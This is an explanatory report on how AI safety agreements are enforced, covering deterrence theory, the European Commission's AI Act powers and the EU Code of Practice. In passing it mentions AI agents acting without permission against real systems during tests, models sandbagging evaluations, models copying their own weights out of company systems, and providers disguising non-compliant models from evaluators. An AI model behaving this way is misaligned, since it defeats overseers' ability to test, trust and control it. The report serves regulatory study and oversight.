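# Enforcing AI safety agreements through EU law, international accords and AI safety institutes

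## What it takes to enforce an AI safety agreement

An AI safety agreement is a rule or promise about how companies build, test and release advanced artificial intelligence, meant to prevent serious harm. Such harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. Some agreements are laws or treaties, while others are declarations that governments sign at summits or voluntary promises by companies. Most concern general-purpose AI models, which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines as models that can perform many tasks and that other firms can build into many products.

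Enforcing an AI safety agreement means finding out whether the parties have kept to it and imposing consequences if they have not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found only 22 percent of the provisions in binding law. Even a binding law may go unenforced for years, while a company may keep a promise that no court could enforce.

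### The five parts of enforcement

Enforcement needs a rule precise enough to break, a party bound by it, a way to detect a breach, a body entitled to decide that a breach occurred, and a consequence. A speed limit has all five: a number on a sign, a driver, a camera, a court and a fine. If the sign read "drive responsibly" instead, the camera could not measure whether a driver had complied.

The rule, the bound party and the deciding body correspond to a scheme from political science. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international rules by their obligation (whether they legally bind anyone), their precision (whether they define the required conduct unambiguously) and their delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply them). Each can be strong while the others are weak. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere,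 in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but gives a third party almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left detection and consequences out of that scheme. They wanted to separate what a rule is from whether anyone obeys it, and they observed that almost no international institution is backed by a sovereign who can compel obedience. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Some think central institutions can hold states to their agreements without much punishment; others think punishment is essential but that states inflict it on one another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an AI agreement that relies on states to punish one another. Governments would add devices to AI chips that let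 other states check how the chips are used. The devices would not punish a state that broke the rules, but other states would retaliate, probably in part by ceasing to comply themselves.

Monitoring means continually collecting information about what a party to an agreement does. The party can do this itself, for example when a developer logs the behaviour of its own systems. Verification means that someone other than that party checks whether it is doing what it agreed to do. A sanction is a penalty for breaking the agreement, such as a fine, loss of market access or a trade measure.

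The control of nuclear weapons shows that verifying compliance and punishing breaches can be largely separate. States make their commitments in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this arrangement as a precedent for AI. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agency mostly refers apparent breaches to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. A breach may therefore go unpunished even when inspectors do their work well. If a party refuses to cooperate with inspectors, however, an agreement can treat that refusal as a breach in itself.

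### Kinds of agreement

The agreements differ in what stands behind them.

| Kind | What gives it force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature's authority, which regulators and courts apply | The EU's AI Act |
| Code backed by statute | Companies sign voluntarily, and following the code helps them show that they meet a legal duty | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, July 2025 |
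| Treaty | International law, for the states that ratify it; they must then regulate their own companies | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, 2024 |
| Political declaration | The public word of those who sign | The Paris Call, November 2026 |
| Company pledge | The company's reputation | Safety commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| Testing agreement | The developer's consent to let a government institute examine its model | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of models that developers choose to submit |

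A declaration can have the same content as a treaty without binding anyone. Six governments and ten companies back the Paris Call, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies agreed to some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. These promises are fairly concrete, but BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was not clear how anyone would enforce them.

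Company pledges have the same weakness. OpenAI promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but the pledge carried no penalty for breaking it. The press later reported that OpenAI had not kept the promise, as *Against racing to AGI* notes (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states and firms often prefer weaker forms of agreement, and that these can have advantages over precise and binding law. Weak agreements suit subjects, such as AI, on which governments still disagree about the norms or guard their independence closely. They can also become stricter over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise rules, and the parties then developed a procedure for dealing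 with non-compliance that seems to have had some effect. However, Abbott and colleagues also note that the rules on whaling stayed about as legalized as before.

### The deterrence condition

The standard account of why a penalty works comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a company that cares only about its average financial result, this reduces to a short condition. Breach is unattractive when

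p × S > G

where *p* is the probability that the company is caught and punished, *S* is the sanction and *G* is the gain from the breach.

Suppose that a developer can save €20 million by skipping a required safety test. All the figures here are invented.

| | Large fine, little detection | Small fine, much detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €500 million | €50 million |
| Probability of detection and punishment | 2% | 60% |
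| Expected penalty | €10 million | €30 million |
| Gain from breach | €20 million | €20 million |
| Average result of breach | €10 million gained | €10 million lost |

The fine that is ten times larger deters less. To make the first regime an effective deterrent, legislators would have to raise the fine above €1 billion, or the regulator would have to raise the probability above 4 percent.

That probability is the product of three others. Someone has to notice the breach, the deciding body has to find against the company, and the penalty has to survive an appeal. If the chances of these are 50, 40 and 50 percent (again, invented figures), the company faces a 10 percent risk of a penalty, even though half of all breaches are noticed. A weak deciding body can therefore keep the risk low even when detection is good.

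*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) runs a similar calculation for companies under India's data-protection law and adds the loss of reputation to the fine. In its illustrative figures, compliance costs 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), while the maximum fine and the reputational loss total 350 crore. Complying therefore saves money if the probability that a breach occurs, is detected and is sanctioned exceeds 2.9 percent. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. This holds because the fine is already large relative to the cost of compliance; if the fine were trivial, better detection would achieve little.

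In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the probability of being caught, so a government could in theory dismiss most of its inspectors and threaten ruinous fines instead. In practice, a company cannot pay more than it has, and legislators cap fines. The AI Act's cap is 3 percent of yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

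Evidence also suggests that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Becker reported this as a common view among people with judicial experience, and acknowledged that no prominent theory explained it. Later research supports this view, and Nagin's *Deterrence* narrows the finding to the certainty of apprehension. This research concerns individual offenders. According to the NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Department of Justice, severity does little partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes. An AI company's lawyers know the maximum fine, so the finding may apply only partly to AI developers.

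### What the condition leaves out

Reputational damage can be added to the sanction, as in the Indian example, but it also deters breaches where there is no legal sanction. A developer that breaks a public promise may lose customers or staff. Habit is harder to include in the formula, because a company with a testing team and a release procedure will usually keep testing without working out each time whether a breach would benefit it.

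A fine can even weaken such habits. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a study by Gneezy and Rustichini of daycare centres that began to fine parents for late pickups. More parents came late, because they saw the fine as the price of permission to be late. A wealthy developer could see a modest fine the same way.

The condition also compares one sum of money with another, which makes little sense if the harm is irreversible. A fine cannot recover a dangerous model that thieves have copied, or bring back people killed in an attack that the model made possible. For such harms, a regulator needs the power to stop an activity beforehand, and the threat of a later penalty is a poor substitute.

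A state or company has little reason to fear a fine in three years if it expects to have a decisive strategic advantage in two. Theorists use this term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a lead would be easy to get, since rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres where it runs. But an actor that wrongly expected to get one would be just as hard to deter.

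The gain from breach also depends on what rivals do. The same paper sets out the reasoning of those who favour a race to build AI at least as capable as humans in every field. In this reasoning, two powers each receive 3 units of benefit if neither races and 2 if both do, while a power that races alone receives 4 and leaves its rival with 0. An expected penalty of more than 1 unit would keep a power from racing while its rival holds back, but it would have to exceed 2 if the rival were already racing. The paper's numbers show only an order of preference, so the exact thresholds mean little, but a penalty that deters racing while everyone complies may be too small once one power defects.

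### Why AI is hard to bring under the five parts

Precise rules quickly become outdated because developers change their models from month to month. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its most demanding class if training used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). This threshold is easy to administer, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the computing used in pre-training, the first main stage of a language model's training, as an example of a proxy that went wrong. It argues that legislators must be able to change such thresholds. Some systems may be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests.

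Most of the evaluation and verification provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined name a type of test or audit but do not define what counts as failure. One way to deal with this is to pair a loose rule with a strong body that decides what it means, but this takes years and many decided cases. Competition law in the United States and Europe began that way, and the European courts and the Commission gradually gave its vague articles a definite meaning.

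Most governments have difficulty binding the developers of leading AI models, because most of these developers are companies in the United States and China. Other states can neither license nor tax these companies, but they can set conditions for entry to their markets, as the EU does. People disagree about how far these conditions affect models sold elsewhere. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for Europe. Others argue that the EU's Code of Practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that companies that sign it will find it cheaper to apply those measures worldwide.

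Breaches are hard to detect because companies hold the evidence. Baker and colleagues observe that testing only public products will miss a model that a company uses internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the test and adjust the answers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes how a provider could blend two non-compliant models so that the evidence visible from outside resembles that of a compliant one. Most rules do not provide for an outside check. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering both. Among 39 outright prohibitions, 27 specify no means of detecting a breach.

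Bodies with the authority to make decisions are even rarer. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can act on its findings. The other ten can establish that a model is dangerous but must then rely on persuasion.

The consequence for breaking an agreement may come too late, because harm can occur before a model is released. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers reported that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A rule that takes effect when a company puts a model on the market does not clearly cover a model still in the laboratory. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but people familiar with the Commission's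 thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

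## The European Commission's powers under the AI Act

National authorities supervise most AI products in the EU, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, take the model off the EU market and fine its provider. The Act sets separate conditions for using each power.

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's powers to investigate and fine them began a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). During that year, the Commission could ask providers to comply but had no power to compel them.

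Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Newer models don't get this extra time, so the exception matters less as developers replace the older ones.

### Who must comply

Article 2 applies the rules to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. A provider also does this when it builds the model into its own product, such as a chatbot, and offers that product in the EU. Companies that fine-tune another firm's model (train it further for their own purposes) become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

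The rules may not apply to a provider that uses its own model only internally, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission does not extend this exception to models with systemic risk.

Most of the Act's safety duties for general-purpose AI models apply to those with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through the products built on it. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because it could harm health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

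In the amended text that the Commission publishes online, Article 51 puts a model in the class if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training above the 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a presumption of such capabilities. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need

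6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

and would fall just inside the class. The Commission can change this threshold itself as the technology develops, unless the European Parliament or the governments in the Council object, normally within three months.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this, and the Commission can reject the argument. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it. If the Commission designated a model on its own assessment, the provider can request a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models that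 it classes as posing systemic risk.

### What a provider can breach

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform companies that build on it, unless the model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact.

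Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces with the Act's definitions, adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
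- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The Commission will probably find it easier to prove a breach of Article 53 than of Article 55. Anyone can check whether a provider has published a summary of its training data, even if people disagree about whether the summary is detailed enough. Article 55 requires "adequate" security and tests that reflect the state of the art, but it sets no threshold for either, so competent engineers could disagree about whether a provider has complied. A provider that does not follow the Code of Practice must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, so it shares the burden of explaining what these vague terms require.

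### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

Article 89 lets the Commission's AI Office monitor, without waiting for a complaint, whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to codes of practice. It also gives downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on someone else's model, the right to complain. A complaint must set out the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the company thinks the model's provider broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the complaint form that the Commission opened on 31 July 2026.

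Downstream providers work with a model every day and may notice errors in its documentation. They are less likely to know whether the developer skipped a test before release. Some may also be reluctant to complain about a company they depend on.

Members of the public have no equivalent right. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. (An AI system is a product, such as a chatbot, that has a model as a component.) The Commission tells people not to use the tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Someone who believes that a developer tested a model badly can still write to the Commission, but has no formal standing as a complainant.

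Employees have another route, a secure and anonymous whistleblower tool for eligible professionals, according to Pessi Honkasalo, a Finnish technology lawyer quoted in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. This could be the most valuable of the channels for safety testing, since evidence of a skipped test is usually inside the company.

The Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also warn the Office about a model. Under Article 90, it may send a reasoned warning, called a "qualified alert", if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can respond by designating the model or using its investigative powers, but it does not have to. The Panel cannot itself demand anything from a provider, but it can ask the Commission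 to demand information on its behalf.

### Requests for information

The Commission can request information from a provider without first suspecting a breach. Article 91 lets it ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require the provider to keep, and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the Panel prompts the request, the information must be necessary and proportionate to the Panel's work.

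When the Commission requests information from a provider, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider must answer. Its lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. A false answer can lead to a fine even if the model complies with every other rule.

The Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request, and again before asking for access to a model or requiring measures. These talks can save both sides time, but the provider may also learn from them what the Commission suspects.

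### Evaluation with access to the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Office may do this to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered through written questions under Article 91 is insufficient. For a model with systemic risk, it may also investigate risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, and it does not have to send written questions first.

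The Act mentions access through an API (an interface through which software sends requests to a model) and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what else the Commission may require, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with the model, and may receive every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

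A company can add filters that block a model's dangerous answers, and an evaluator who sees only the filtered public product cannot tell how the model behaves without them. With internal access, the evaluator can test the model with and without the filters. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could read the test questions and adjust the model before the next round. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity for the connection.

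The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, and normally finds others through an open call. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the two had a contract in at least the preceding twelve months. Providers may object to an expert in writing. The contract check could be awkward to apply, since many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. However, the regulation does not state that every past contract disqualifies an expert.

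### Measures, withdrawal and binding commitments

Once the Commission knows enough, Article 93 lets it request measures from the provider "where necessary and appropriate". The word "request" is milder than the power, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The article allows three kinds of measure:

| Measure | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
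| Measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None |

The top row does not include Article 55, so if a provider has neglected its adversarial testing, the Commission cannot use the power in that row to make it run the tests. The Commission can require measures against the risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious concern. It could still fine the provider for breaching Article 55, since the rules on fines cover the Act's relevant provisions generally. The Commission can therefore punish a failure to manage systemic risk more directly than it can order the provider to correct that failure.

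Taking a model off the market, the measure in the bottom row, is the most drastic one available, yet the text requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. EU law requires public authorities in general to act proportionately, so the Commission would need to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. Recall is also of limited use against a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies already in circulation will stay there.

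The provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering, during the structured dialogue, to take measures that would address a systemic risk at EU level. If the Commission is satisfied, it may adopt a decision that makes these commitments legally binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. For example, if an evaluation showed that a model was unusually good at breaking into computer networks, its provider might offer to restrict those abilities to vetted security firms and to test the restriction every three months.

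Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, in which companies under investigation offer to change their behaviour. The procedure is faster for the Commission because it need not prove a breach, and the provider avoids a finding against it. But nobody then establishes what the law required, which matters because the AI Act leaves so many terms undefined.

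The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, if the provider supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. It is less clear whether breaking a commitment is itself a ground for a fine. Article 101 mentions failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but a lawyer could argue that the Commission did not request a commitment that the provider volunteered.

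### Stopping a model in an emergency

The procedures described so far could take months, which is too slow if a model is about to cause serious harm. The implementing regulation therefore allows the Commission to take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission may then order the provider to keep the model off the market.

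Interim measures are the closest the EU rules come to a power to stop an activity before it causes harm, but their legal basis may be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two paragraphs of the Act, which let it lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. Neither those paragraphs nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. A provider ordered to take such measures could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that Parliament and the Council never granted. The Commission could answer that a procedure for punishing infringements is of little use without a way to prevent irreparable damage in the meantime.

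### Fines and the rights of the provider

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently done any of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

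Three of these four grounds concern obstructing the Commission's work, so a provider that refuses to cooperate risks a fine for the refusal, even if the Commission never proves what the provider was hiding.

The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here is the calculation for two invented firms:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
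| Worldwide turnover, preceding year | €2 billion | €200 million |
| 3 percent of turnover | €60 million | €6 million |
| Maximum fine | €60 million | €15 million |
| Maximum fine as a share of turnover | 3% | 7.5% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the firm, the larger the cap is relative to its turnover.

Suppose that either firm could save €20 million by skipping a required test, as in the earlier deterrence example. Firm A would have reason to comply if it thought the chance of receiving the maximum fine was more than one in three. Firm B would come out €5 million ahead by skipping the test, even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine. Complying can therefore cost a small developer more than the fine, in which case the Commission would have to rely on its power to take the model off the market.

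That power may be the greater threat to Firm A too. If it earns €600 million a year from the model in the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it €150 million in sales, two and a half times the maximum fine. Basing the fine on the preceding year's turnover also favours companies that grow quickly. If Firm A's sales tripled to €6 billion this year, a €60 million fine would be only 1 percent of this year's sales.

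The fine may be far below the cap. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the amount proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

Before it can impose a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to respond and limits the response to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. At this stage the provider also receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not pass what they read to their client. The file does not include the Commission's internal documents.

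Article 94 adds the general safeguards of EU market surveillance law, which also cover measures that involve no fine. The authority must give reasons for its decision, tell the company how to challenge it and normally hear the company before deciding.

The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after it ends if it continued over time. Each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time a court case takes. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine.

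A provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk for the company.

### AI systems after the 2026 Omnibus

The powers described above concern models. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, expanded the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems. The new powers applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

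The AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or another company in its group. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. National authorities remain responsible for some systems built on a company's own model, including those used in critical infrastructure, policing, border control, financial services and the courts, and those related to products such as medical devices.

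The powers over these systems are in several ways stronger than those over models:

| | General-purpose models | AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a formal right to complain | Downstream providers | Any person or organisation |
| Inspection of business premises | No such power in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes, for premises in the EU |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | Mentioned, but with no rate | Up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover |
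| Fine for breaking a binding commitment | Not listed as a separate ground | Listed expressly |

During an inspection, officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can call on the police if the company resists. They must ask a national judge for permission if national law requires it. The judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether it is necessary. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data and explain how its system works.

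A company can pay a single fine and continue the violation, a weakness that daily penalties address. If the 5 percent refers to average daily turnover, Firm A would owe up to about €274,000 for each day of delay. These payments would take about seven months to reach the €60 million maximum fine for a model.

A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. This deadline does not apply when downstream providers complain about a model.

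For most leading developers, the AI Office now supervises both the model and the products the company builds on it. Under the Omnibus, officials may use information from these investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules on models. Documents they find while inspecting a chatbot business might therefore help them in a case about the underlying model, although a company would probably contest an inspection that looked like a pretext. Inspectors could enter only premises in the EU, and most leading developers have their main laboratories elsewhere. To get evidence held outside the EU, the Commission has to rely on requests for information and access to the model, backed by fines and the threat of exclusion from the EU market.

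## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to test models with systemic risk and reduce the risks they find, but it gives little detail on how. On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that supplies much of that detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties come from the Act, so they still apply to companies that do not sign.

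### How the Code gets its legal effect

Article 56 instructs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The measures in a code should be proportionate to the risk, and smaller companies may get simpler ways to comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that this code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

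Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show that it complies by other adequate means.

The Commission says that signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Act goes further for companies that follow harmonised standards, granting them a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators will assume they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the Code's effect by describing it as a presumption of conformity. In principle, the Commission could find that a company that followed the Code had still broken the Act, although this would be awkward after it had called the Code adequate.

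### How the experts drafted it

Nine independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) led the drafting of the safety part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They worked for nine months and took comments from providers, civil society and other experts.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included key performance indicators to measure how well signatories carry out their commitments. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them with sharper reporting commitments, which left regulators with fewer fixed measures for judging a company. The third draft also had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final version has ten. The lower number does not by itself make the final version weaker, since drafters can merge commitments.

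Politicians who had negotiated the Act worried that the Code would narrow it. In March 2025, Benifei and Artigas (2025) and other negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*. They urged her to reject any code that failed to protect society against systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The final text only partly meets this demand, because providers must always assess four named risks but decide for themselves whether other threats, such as those to democratic processes, count as systemic risks of their model.

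The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a form for providers to document their models, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy that the Act requires. Both are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would need it.

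### From safety framework to model report

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the rules in full. A company that signs the code first writes a safety framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks and when it will run quick tests during development. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has now. It has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. At least once a year after release, it must review whether the framework is adequate and record any failure to follow it.

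The next step is to identify the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how harm could occur and then evaluates the model. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skills and tools that a relevant attacker would have. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. The Code suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but may express the estimate in words such as "moderate".

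The company compares these results with its own acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It must explain why a model within its limits is acceptably safe and leave a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

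Safety mitigations include filtering the model's answers and giving access only to vetted users. Security mitigations protect the model against theft. The company chooses which attackers to defend against, but these must include insiders and outside criminal groups. Insiders also include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The Code describes an outside criminal group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company has to prepare for them only if it expects them to attack.

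Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months.

The company must submit the report by the day of release but does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve it. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends its main justification without delay. Officials may therefore first read the evidence after the public has started using the model.

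### Outside evaluation, from the Act to an inspector's questions

The Code requires testing by people outside the company, which the duty to evaluate a model in Article 55 does not. Before releasing a model, signatories must have it tested by qualified evaluators who do not depend on them financially or operationally. They must give the evaluators enough time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission.

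A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

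If a company relies on the second exception, its model report must justify this. The AI Office could ask for records showing when the call opened, what terms the company offered and why it turned applicants away. If the terms allowed only three days of testing on the filtered public product, an official could reasonably doubt that the search was serious.

If an evaluator took part, the official could ask why the company chose it, which versions it tested and for how long. The Future of Life Institute's text also entitles the AI Office to a larger random sample of test inputs and outputs. The company has to pass on the evaluator's own report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If those obligations block it, the Commission might have to make a formal request for information or test the model itself.

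After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This further testing could reveal a problem that an evaluator missed in the weeks before release.

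### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into a number of days for each type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
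| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

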